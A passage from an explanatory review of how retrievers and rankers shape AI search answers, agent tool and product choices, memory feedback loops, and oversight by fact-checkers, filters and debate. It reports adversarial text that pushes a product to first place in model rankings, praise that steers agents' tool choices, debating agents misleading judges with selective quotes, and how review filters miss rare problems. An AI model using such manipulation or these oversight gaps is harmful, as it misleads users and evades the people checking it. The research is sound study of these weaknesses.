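Huang, Goyal and colleagues compared the 100 sites that each system cited most across 11,000 older Google queries. AI Overviews and ordinary Google search shared about 81 of those sites, while GPT-4o mini and ordinary search shared only about 40. This fits the finding that AI Overviews cite pages from far down Google's rankings. Over thousands of questions, AI Overviews cite much the same sites as ordinary search, but they often cite different ones for any single question.

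The products differ most in how often they link to forums and social media, which supplied 13.4% of the links in ordinary search, 8.5% in AI Overviews and 0.1% for GPT-4o mini, which relied far more on encyclopedias. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap for consumer electronics, where community sites made up 34% of Google's results and 1% of Claude's citations. A filter, the ranker or the model's own choice could explain such a gap, but the web itself can't, because the products share it. A lack of licences probably isn't the cause either, since OpenAI has had a deal with Reddit since 2024.

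Leaving out forums may remove the most useful evidence for a question about a faulty laptop, but it may also remove bad advice on a medical question. Chen and colleagues also found that AI products cited newer pages about electronics than Google did, with a median age of 62 to 90 days compared with 130. Their software could date only about 60% of Google's pages, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

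### One answer in place of ten results

When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the two sets of pages overlapped by 45% for ordinary search but by only 18% for AI Overviews. On questions with a yes, no or mixed answer, between 9% and 27% of answers changed within five minutes, even with the models' randomness set to its minimum where the system allowed it. For example, AI Overviews first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later answered that it does. An auditor who asks each question once may therefore mistake ordinary variation for a difference between products.

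An ordinary results page makes disagreement easier to notice. All ten results agreed for only 16% of these questions, whereas an AI product gives a single answer each time. 26% of those answers were "mixed", but even then the user sees only the model's account of the disagreement.

The model also determines how much an answer draws on each page it cites. Huang, Goyal and colleagues split answers into single factual statements and used another model to estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 percentage points above the average of the pages cited with them, while forums and social media scored 22.1 points below. Citing Reddit may therefore suggest that an answer uses a wider range of evidence than it does. But forum posts often contain opinions and personal stories, which rarely support factual statements, so the gap doesn't necessarily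 mean that the model left out useful evidence.

The same study reports that long pages supported more of an answer than short ones. Much of this difference comes from the method, which scored each page by its best-matching passage and so gave long pages more chances to match. When the researchers averaged over passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared.

### Machine-written sources

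Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. Software could read the text of 19,154 of them, and a commercial detector called Pangram classified about 16% of those as machine-written.

The true share may be higher. In the researchers' tests, Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of machine-written pages here, about 23% of the cited pages would be machine-written. This estimate assumes that all 105 articles were machine-written, which the researchers couldn't confirm.

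Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The paper calculates these percentages inconsistently, and ChatGPT's seems to count pages as human-written when the software couldn't read them. The order of the four stays the same when all the rates use the same method.

All four products answered the same questions, so the amount of machine-written text on the web can't explain the nearly fourfold difference between them. Their indexes, filters, rankers or models must treat machine-written pages differently. The audit can't show whether any product prefers these pages, as retrievers with source bias do, because nobody knows what share of the relevant pages on the web is machine-written. If that share were 30%, even Copilot would be citing machine-written pages slightly less often than if it chose relevant pages at random.

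Only 2.9% of the machine-written pages came from the 25 most cited sites, and two-thirds of the sites with any machine-written pages had only one. This spread makes it harder for a developer to check the quality of each site. Machine-written text isn't always inaccurate, and the detector also flagged pages on government and research sites. However, one of the more frequent sources was Factually, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and warns on its homepage that it isn't perfect. A model that cites such a site is relying on another model's summary rather than on the original sources.

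### Partisan sites in election answers

Some websites look like local newspapers but belong to political organisations. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots cited these partisan sites. It published the results in Politico Magazine in September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

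In Alaska, for example, two such sites covered a close Senate race. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, reported that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. Citations give only a site's name, and these names don't reveal who is behind the sites.

The rate was highest for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers, or 70.8%) and lowest for Grok (7 of 24, or 29.2%), with Copilot, Perplexity, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in between. Samples this small are enough to distinguish ChatGPT from Grok, but not to rank the five chatbots between them.

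The prompts involved 12 partisan sites NewsGuard had picked in advance, six on each side. The 48.2% rate therefore applies to subjects these sites cover, and the rate for all election questions is probably lower. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini for $4.95 a month.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. These figures add up to the total, so no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, so the simplest explanation for the gap is that the corpus held more of their articles. If one side publishes three times as many articles as the other, a politically neutral ranker will return about three times as many articles from that side.

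The missing labels are a separate problem, which the model is better placed to fix than the ranker. A model could check who owns an unfamiliar local site before citing it, but it would have to run another search, because publishers rarely disclose political funding on the page itself.

The audit recorded citations, which don't show whether an answer repeated a site's slant. Yet the analysts wrote in their article that voters "are unknowingly being served partisan talking points" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). To support that claim, they would need to compare answers with and without the partisan sites. An August test by NPR and NewsGuard was more favourable to chatbots, which challenged propaganda better than search engines did. Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can contradict a page in its own words.

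Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a related NewsGuard finding from March 2025 that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was publishing false claims mainly to influence chatbots, and only secondarily, if at all, to persuade people directly. When a chatbot repeats such a claim, it can be hard to tell whether the network's tactics worked or its pages simply had no competition. If reputable outlets have never covered a false claim, a question about it will tend to return the pages that make it, whether or not anyone wrote them for chatbots. Better pages on neglected subjects would help fill these gaps, which researchers call data voids, but a different ranker might not.

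### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

A model can slant its evidence through its choice of search query, before any ranker runs. In July 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4, users asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison published an example in which Grok responded by searching X for posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas by Elon Musk, who controls xAI. Willison found no direction to look for Musk's views in the model's visible instructions.

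xAI gave its explanation a few days later. When users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Because it knew that xAI had made it, it then looked for what the company or Musk had said, in order to align itself with them. xAI changed the instructions to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

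The query limited the results to Musk's posts, so even a perfectly balanced ranker could have returned nothing else. An auditor who measured the lean of those results might have blamed X's search engine, but replacing it would not have changed the lean. If xAI's account is right, this was emergent slant, because nobody had asked for it. Outsiders can't check whether something in the training encouraged it.

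Models also decide whether to search. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, GPT-4o with optional search correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching. AI Overviews cited an average of nearly six pages per question and gave Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. But when a query asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death shortly after he died, the same GPT-4o system reported that he was alive. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave no links for most of the factual and shopping questions that Chen and colleagues asked until they explicitly told it to search. In such cases, the information comes from the model's training data, and there are no citations to check.

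### Publishers who write for AI search

Companies have long adapted their websites to rank higher in search engines. Some now adapt their sites so that AI products will cite or recommend them. Marketers call this generative engine optimization. It can be as harmless as stating a product's price clearly. Allaham and Diakopoulos also mention brands that publish machine-written lists of the best products and rank their own first.

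*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, by Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), measures how much added text can change a product's rank. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, the top ten Amazon results for products in 15 categories and asked for a ranking. The models largely kept Amazon's order, and the last product almost never reached their top five. When the researchers added text to that product's description, their best method moved it to first place in 80.3% of trials on average. The text was designed to win, so this is the upper range of what a determined seller could achieve, and newer models may be less susceptible.

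In the test, the shopping site's ranker largely determined the recommendations when there was no optimized text, but the seller did when there was. Someone who audited the system by recording only which product came first would attribute both results to the model.

The model's own knowledge can weaken the ranker's influence. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products and firms from search excerpts, then shuffled the excerpts. Well-known names, such as car brands, moved by an average of 2.3 places, and little-known ones, such as local law firms, moved by 4.2. Telling the model to use only the excerpts reduced these averages to 1.5 and 0.5, respectively. The researchers conclude that the model ranks well-known names mostly from memory. Their other test supports this less clearly, because swapping two names throughout the excerpts moved both groups' rankings hardly more than shuffling did.

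Small firms may gain the most from optimizing their pages, since the model has the least information about them. They also lose the most from a low position in the search results. To find out whether optimization changed a real recommendation, a researcher could ask a model the same question twice, once with the current page and once with an archived copy from before the edit, keeping the other results and their order fixed.

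## From beliefs to actions, and back into the index

When a chatbot recommends a laptop, a person still decides whether to buy it. An agent that can spend money or run software acts on the list it receives, and it can't choose anything that isn't on it.

### Tools that the retriever misses

Agents act by calling tools, such as functions that send an email or look up an account. When a catalogue contains hundreds of tools, a retriever often selects the few the agent sees. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effects of this selection in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with 456 functions. An agent attempted 60 tasks twice, once with the functions each task required and once with the top 16 from a trained retriever called COLT.

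For 21 tasks, COLT returned every required function, and the agent completed all 21. For the other 39, at least one was missing, and the agent completed only 2. Those tasks were harder, but the same agent completed 26 of them when it had the right functions.

Retrievers rarely return complete sets because a task often needs several functions and the request mentions only some of them. A request to pay a friend may not mention logging in. If a task needs six functions, which is typical in AppWorld, and a retriever has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it will find all six only 26% of the time. Across 345 requests, ordinary keyword and dense retrievers returned the full set in their top 16 at most 6.4% of the time. COLT, which had been trained on similar requests, returned it 32.8% of the time.

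Zhang also tested a method in which a language model browses the catalogue step by step. It did about as well as COLT but took five minutes per request. It most often failed by finding the function named in the request but not the functions that supply that function's inputs.

### Choosing between interchangeable tools

Several tools on a list may do the same job. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five such tools, including weather services and translators, and gave seven models 100 requests per group. They repeated each request with the list in five different orders, so that every tool appeared once in every position. Their measure of bias is

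δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to provider i. The same formula measures position bias if Pᵢ is the share that went to position i. A model that always chose the same provider would score 0.8 for provider bias and 0 for position bias. One that always chose the first tool would score the reverse. Both would average 0.4.

The seven models' average bias scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.38, so their choices were far from even. DeepSeek-V3.2 depended more on position (0.50) than on provider (0.25), while the largest Qwen3 model depended more on provider (0.33) than on position (0.17). Larger models were less biased overall. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request, which is also what a retriever scores. But a regression on this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation.

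The order of options also affects what newer models choose. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), two small GPT-5.4 models chose between two tools with identical descriptions, and each picked the first about 86% of the time. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first only 21% of the time. Order had no effect on the smaller of the two GPT-5.4 models when only one tool covered the region or language the task needed.

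Wang then added praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", to one tool's description. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share by about 43 percentage points. Praise never led the GPT-5.4 models to pick a tool with the wrong coverage, but it did lead them to overlook numerical limits. When a praised tool's limit, such as its maximum file size, was too low for the task, the smaller model chose it 51% of the time, up from 16% without praise, and the larger model chose it 21% of the time, up from 0%.

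### Where a product appears on the page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. One can calculate from their estimates how often each model would choose a product in a given position if all eight products were otherwise identical. If position had no effect, each model would choose the product in any given position 12.5% of the time.

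| Model | Best position | Share there | Worst position | Share there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

The models that Jin and colleagues tested also tended to follow Amazon's order, possibly because Amazon places better products higher. Random placement rules out that explanation here. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when the models received a plain ranked list instead of a picture of the page.

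Badges from the shop had large effects too. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the share to 20–43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%.

Newer releases followed explicit instructions about budget, colour and brand almost perfectly, but still made mistakes when one product was only slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4 missed a product rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones in 28.7% of trials. Updates can also change a bias without removing it. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row, so a shop page arranged to suit the preview would have had the opposite effect on the official release. These models all date from 2025, so current agents may have different preferences.

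### Prestige and paper recommendations

Researchers now ask language models which papers to read. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested how much signs of prestige affect the answer. They wrote 250 questions about computer science and gave eight models ten candidate papers for each. Every entry included the paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' names, affiliations and citation records.

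The researchers kept the titles, abstracts and order of the papers the same throughout. Swapping the signs of authority between high- and low-ranking papers changed 39.2% of the recommendations, and giving middle-ranking papers inflated signs of authority changed 21.7%.

These figures overstate how much prestige affects recommendations. The models ran at their default settings, so some recommendations could have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same, and the rates don't subtract those changes. Only 40.9% of the recommendations that changed after the swap moved to a paper with more apparent authority, compared with 68.2% of those that changed after the inflation.

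High-ranking papers made up 30% of the candidates. They received 52.1% of the recommendations with their true details and 32.5% after the swap. Low-ranking papers made up 20% of the candidates, and their share of the recommendations rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Reversing the signs of authority removed the high-ranking papers' advantage without transferring it to the low-ranking ones, which suggests that the models used both content and prestige. The inflated details raised the middle-ranking papers' share only slightly, from 20.8% to 22.8%.

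The swap altered fewer recommendations from newer and larger models. It altered 22.4% of those from GPT-5.4, 24.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.9% from Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 33% to 63% from five small open models. In a pilot with three small models, the venue had the largest effect and the authors' institutions had almost none.

Using prestige can be reasonable, because acceptance by a selective venue is some evidence of quality that an abstract can't provide. Jinadu and colleagues count the influence of prestige as bias because the user asked only which paper best addressed the question, and the model didn't disclose that it had considered anything else.

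Telling the models to ignore all prestige changed their explanations more than their choices. The share of explanations that mentioned authority fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction made the three newest models slightly more sensitive to the swap.

### How early choices become lasting leads

If recommended papers attract citations, and citations attract more recommendations, a small early advantage could grow. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of feedback with 48 newly generated songs. They adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose music after seeing how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

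Each agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it wished. Every recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn. In the stronger version of the experiment, software also sorted the titles by count. The first agent saw the titles in random order, each with a count of zero. Songs that the first few agents happened to recommend then rose to the top with a visible lead, so later agents were more likely to pick them. A song that nobody picked couldn't gain any recommendations, however good its lyrics were.

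For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate groups of 720 agents that saw counts in sorted lists, and eight more that saw counts with the songs in random order. Another 1,440 agents chose without seeing counts, which showed how popular each song was when agents decided independently. In both versions with counts, different groups of the same model produced different hits.

The table shows how well a song's early share of recommendations and its independent popularity predicted its share in the groups with counts. The early share is the song's share among the first 30 participants in a group, and it is compared with the song's share among everyone who came later. The numbers are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

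| Participants | Counts only: first 30 | Counts only: independent popularity | Counts and sorting: first 30 | Counts and sorting: independent popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Eight other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

With sorted lists, early choices predicted later ones better than independent popularity did in all 13 models. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices almost perfectly (0.998), while independent popularity barely predicted them (0.12). In the second half of the experiment, people's choices moved back towards the independently popular songs in 15 of 16 groups. The models showed no such overall trend with sorted lists.

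More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, the outcomes for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied slightly less from group to group than people's did. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read the lyrics of different songs. The agents also had no correct answer to find, so the experiment can't show whether they would still herd given clear evidence against the popular choice.

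The agents may have favoured songs at the top of a sorted list simply because of their position. Hashemi and colleagues checked this using the agents that saw titles in random order without counts. Most models picked about equally often from every position, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early ones. People choosing independently favoured the top of the list much more strongly. The researchers infer that position explains less of the models' herding than of people's, so the models' response to popularity may exceed people's by even more than the results suggest.

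Agents also herded when songs were shown with counts in random order, which supports this inference because position couldn't systematically favour any song. But a model may give more weight to the top of a list when the prompt says it is sorted by popularity, and a test with a random order can't detect that. The researchers propose listing the least popular songs first, which would separate a preference for early positions from a preference for popular songs, but they didn't run this test. The weak position effect doesn't contradict the results for tools and products, because agents could choose songs by title, while identical tools differ only in position.

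### Feedback through an agent's memory

Some agents store records of past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones when a new task arrives, so an agent's own output becomes part of its candidate pool. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for adding records, mostly with GPT-4o mini. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three agents completed correctly, each starting with a small stock of examples.

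| Records added to memory | Questions about medical records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. This helped if the stored output was right, but it also led agents to repeat mistakes and store them again. Storing every output therefore did worse than adding none. The best rule for choosing what to store required the correct answers, which a working agent usually doesn't have.

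Other agents store general rules that they infer from their records. A faulty rule can lead to a faulty action, and the record of that action can lead the agent to infer the same rule again, even after someone has deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They tested three models on three sets of tasks. In seven of the nine combinations, agents that retrieved both rules and records did worse than agents that retrieved only records. For example, Llama 4 Scout's success rate on simulated science tasks was 7.2% with both and 20.0% with records alone. Both exceptions involved Gemma 4 31B.

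The rules may have taken up room that more useful records would have filled, so lower success doesn't prove that errors were reproducing. The researchers also found associations between earlier and later rules, which they describe as consistent with error reproduction. Their alternative, which writes fresh guidance for each task and then discards it, beat the other three memory designs in eight of the nine combinations. But it also chose how to use the records for each task, which may explain part of the gain.

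### From an answer back to the index

A similar loop could form on the web. A model writes an answer from retrieved pages, someone publishes the answer, and a retriever returns it when another model asks a related question.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop. Kim and colleagues changed a model's answers by changing only the retriever, which shows that retrieved text shapes answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos found in an audit that AI products retrieve text that appears to be machine-written. But detecting machine-written text doesn't show whether the model searched the web before writing it, or which pages it read. Some retrievers also have source bias, but nobody outside the companies that run commercial search systems knows whether those systems have it too.

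The loop could also turn source bias into a slant towards one side of a question. If a slanted ranker supplied the documents for thousands of published answers, those answers would lean the same way, and a retriever that favours machine-written text would then spread the slant further. This is a plausible inference from separate findings, but none of these studies followed particular claims from retrieved pages into published answers and back into search results, which would be necessary to confirm it.

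Published text can also influence later models through training. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with descriptions of one language-detection tool. The model then chose that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. The text was far more repetitive than ordinary web pages, so the result shows that this influence exists but not how strong it normally is.

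Whether the loop amplifies an error depends partly on how models summarise disagreement. Suppose 40% of the pages on a question support a false claim, and the ranker is 1.2 times as likely to pick a supporting page as an opposing one. Supporting pages then make up 44% of what models read. If each round of published answers adds 10% to the pool, and the answers support the claim in the same proportion as the pages the models read, supporting pages reach 44% of the pool after ten rounds and pass half after 25.

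Now suppose each answer states only the majority view among nine documents. With the same ranker, about 37% of the new pages support the claim, so the share of supporting pages in the pool falls. With a ranker twice as likely to pick supporting pages, 67% of the new pages support it, and the share rises quickly. Answers that report only the majority view can therefore correct a weak slant but strengthen a strong one.

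## How selection can mislead oversight

Checking answers before publication could keep errors from returning to the index and misleading other models. But the people and models who check the answers also see only what a retriever or filter selects, so an answer can pass a careful check because evidence that would have changed the verdict was left out.

### Accurate citations and missing documents

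A common way to check an AI answer is to confirm that each cited page supports the sentence citing it. Suppose an answer concludes that a minimum wage rise caused job losses in one city, and it cites three studies accurately. A fourth study found that a large employer had closed for unrelated reasons, which explains the losses. The retriever ranked that study twelfth, but the model received only the top ten documents. The answer is wrong because the model never saw the fourth study, yet every citation passes because the check covers only documents the model was shown.

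In the experiment described earlier, Perez and colleagues' agents persuaded judge models of wrong answers by quoting real sentences from a passage and leaving out the rest. Even a stronger judge could not have found the missing sentences by reading the quotes more closely.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates two kinds of failure. In one, the judge has the decisive passage but misreads it, so searching again wastes money. In the other, the retriever never returned the passage, and "no judge can recover it". Systems that look for misleading omissions therefore bring in outside material. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), for example, describes a detector that compares a news article with its wider context and states the fact the article omitted. Models struggle without such material. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models can often tell from a claim and its context how readers will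 interpret a message, but are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads, particularly when that depends on omitted information.

### Changing the evidence a checker reads

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same claims several times with different evidence. Some claims came from AVeriTeC, which contains real claims that fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Others came from ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. The table shows how often the model's verdict matched the official one.

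| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from a keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| The same, with a second search on request | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Passages chosen by human annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model judged 51 of the 63 claims correctly without evidence, but only 24 after reading the search results. It requested a second search for 16 claims and judged the other 47 using only the first three passages.

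These figures don't show how many claims the model misjudged because the passages misled it. It could answer that the evidence was insufficient, which is a sensible response to irrelevant passages but counts as wrong if the fact-checkers reached a firm verdict. The search also returned poor evidence rather than one-sided evidence. Still, the same checker can score very well or very badly depending on its retriever.

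What a model learned in training limits how far evidence can steer it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a claim and cite the sentences that settled it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. On claims about Wikipedia topics, GPT-4o mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% and 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% and 2%. Some of the remaining sentences may also have supported the claims, but the researchers found signs inside Llama that it was falling back on its training.

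Relying on memory can protect a checker from a bad retriever, but it may also lead the checker to approve an answer whose citations don't support it. Memory doesn't help the checker verify claims about last week's news or a company's private records.

Deng and colleagues then trained Llama to answer "not enough information" when the supporting sentences were missing. After training, it kept less than 1% of its accuracy when they deleted the sentences it cited, and its accuracy with full evidence rose from 83% to 96%. This training makes a checker better at noticing missing support, but it wouldn't help with the minimum wage answer above, where only the counterevidence is missing.

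Models often decline to judge a claim when they have nothing relevant to read. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models 300 AVeriTeC claims, removing the annotators' evidence and leaving only passages about other claims. The models gave a firm verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims and declined on the rest. Relevant documents that all come from one side don't give a model this reason to decline.

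True documents can mislead a model when they are about a slightly different question. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models had answered correctly without any context, then gave the models a statement that was true but didn't apply to the question. On average, they switched to the wrong answer it suggested 29% of the time. The rate was 16% to 26% for five models and 73% for the sixth, OLMo-2-13B. False statements that did apply misled them 75% of the time, so checking documents for accuracy removes the larger danger but leaves a substantial one.

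### Judges that leave out one side themselves

A model can still give a one-sided verdict after it receives the missing documents. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested model judges on 150 AVeriTeC claims with evidence on both sides. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three model judges read both parts and returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

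The judges could answer "conflicting", and their prompt included guidance on when to use that verdict, three examples, and an instruction not to force such cases into a yes or no. Even so, four current models gave a one-sided verdict on 21% to 48% of the claims, and the panel did so on 19%.

The judges' failure to see the conflict explains only part of this. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, the two judges that passed the validity checks recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had ignored it in their verdicts. Models in an earlier experiment similarly adopted solutions they could recognise as invalid. The exact rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels for conflicting evidence, which nobody has independently validated.

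A person who reads only the verdict on face masks can't tell whether the retriever missed the qualification or the judge disregarded it.

### Reviewing only what a filter surfaces

Developers can't read every conversation or action that an AI system records, so they often use a filter to pick which records people review. If the filter finds some problems more easily than others, the reviewed records will misrepresent how common each problem is.

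Suppose 50 of 10,000 records contain problem A and 50 contain problem B. A filter selects 200 records for review, including 90% of the A cases but only 4% of the B cases. Reviewers therefore see 45 cases of A and 2 of B. Even if they judge every record correctly, they could conclude that B is much rarer than A.

If reviewers know the surfacing rates, they can estimate the total number of cases by dividing the number surfaced by the rate. For A, 45/0.9 is 50, and for B, 2/0.04 is also 50. The estimate for B is fragile, though, because it rests on two cases. A filter with a 4% chance of surfacing each B case would surface none of the 50 about 13% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero. If it surfaced four, the estimate would be 100. Reviewers who wrongly believed that the filter surfaced 20% of B cases would estimate 10 from the same two cases.

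To learn the true rate of B, reviewers have to look at records the filter did not surface. The other 9,800 records contain 48 cases of B, and a random check of 200 of them has about a 63% chance of including at least one. Finding none would not confirm that B is rare, because there could still be up to about 145 cases among the 9,800 (at 95% confidence). Finding one would suggest about 49 cases among the 9,800. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to check about 590 records.

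This point follows from arithmetic, but none of the studies described here measures such a distortion in the review of AI systems. Content moderation offers an analogy. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024), a former congressional investigator describes how Facebook's software reduced the reach of posts it rated as likely to contain hate speech or incitement. To catch most of the offending posts, the company had to act on posts flagged with low confidence. Reviewers who read only high-confidence flags would have missed most of the offending posts.

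Facebook also struggled to recognise political groups less than two weeks old, which included many in the "Stop the Steal" movement that disputed the 2020 election result. A new kind of misbehaviour by an AI system could escape a filter in the same way, because the filter's developers would have few examples of it. If they then retrained the filter on what reviewers found, the training data would contain 45 cases of A and 2 of B. The gap could widen, much as a document that never appears in search results can't get the clicks that would raise its rank.

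### Checkers that share a retriever

When two models agree on an answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct if both got their documents from the same retriever, because those documents may have led both to the same mistake.

Suppose a retriever misses the decisive document for 200 of 1,000 questions. The system being checked answers wrongly on 10% of the 800 questions where it has that document (80 errors) and on 60% of the 200 where it doesn't (120 errors). Suppose also that the checker catches an error exactly when it has the decisive document. If the checker uses a separate retriever of the same quality, whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, it would have the document for 80% of the 200 wrong answers and catch 160. If it uses the same retriever and queries, it would catch only 80, and adding more checkers with the same setup would not catch any of the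 other 120.

A checker that writes its own queries may get different documents from the same retriever, as some models did in the tests described earlier when told to search for opposing evidence. But two different retrievers may have similar blind spots if their developers trained them on the same data, as many did with MS MARCO. The work described here covers models that make similar mistakes or read the same documents. None of it compares checkers that share a retriever with checkers that don't, so the size of the problem is unknown.

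Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten model judges made the same errors. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

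Ten judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges, as the researchers report. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two AI systems, one system looked significantly better when the judges were treated as independent, but not after accounting for shared errors.

A judge can also share errors with the model it grades. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. Using a different kind of judge may not solve this, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and judges of another type.

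Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate procedure helps when given the same evidence. In their "Tribunal", an advocate and a challenger each quote passages for or against the claim, and software confirms that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes without being shown which side offered it, and the software derives a verdict or abstains. With the annotators' evidence included, a single judge model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 of the 300 claims. Asking it five times and taking the majority verdict raised this to 196. Using the Tribunal's verdict whenever it reached one, and the judge's otherwise, gave 195 with a similar amount of computation.

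The Tribunal's separate roles therefore had no advantage over repeated reading. Using a larger auditor, or one from a different model family, did not make its firm verdicts more accurate or more independent of the single judge. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, majority voting also failed to correct most errors.

### Debates over hidden documents

Debate addresses omission more directly, since each side has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. In a common test, two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge can't read, quoting it as evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, because debate brings relevant passages to the judge's attention.

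In those tests, both debaters can read the whole text. If they depended on a retriever instead, neither could quote a document the retriever did not return. In the minimum wage example, a debater arguing against job losses might attack the three cited studies, but could not mention the employer's closure unless one of its searches found the fourth study. The judge would hear the debaters argue over the same incomplete evidence. This follows from how debate works, but the studies described here did not test it by restricting what the debaters could retrieve.

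### The Facebook experiment of 2020

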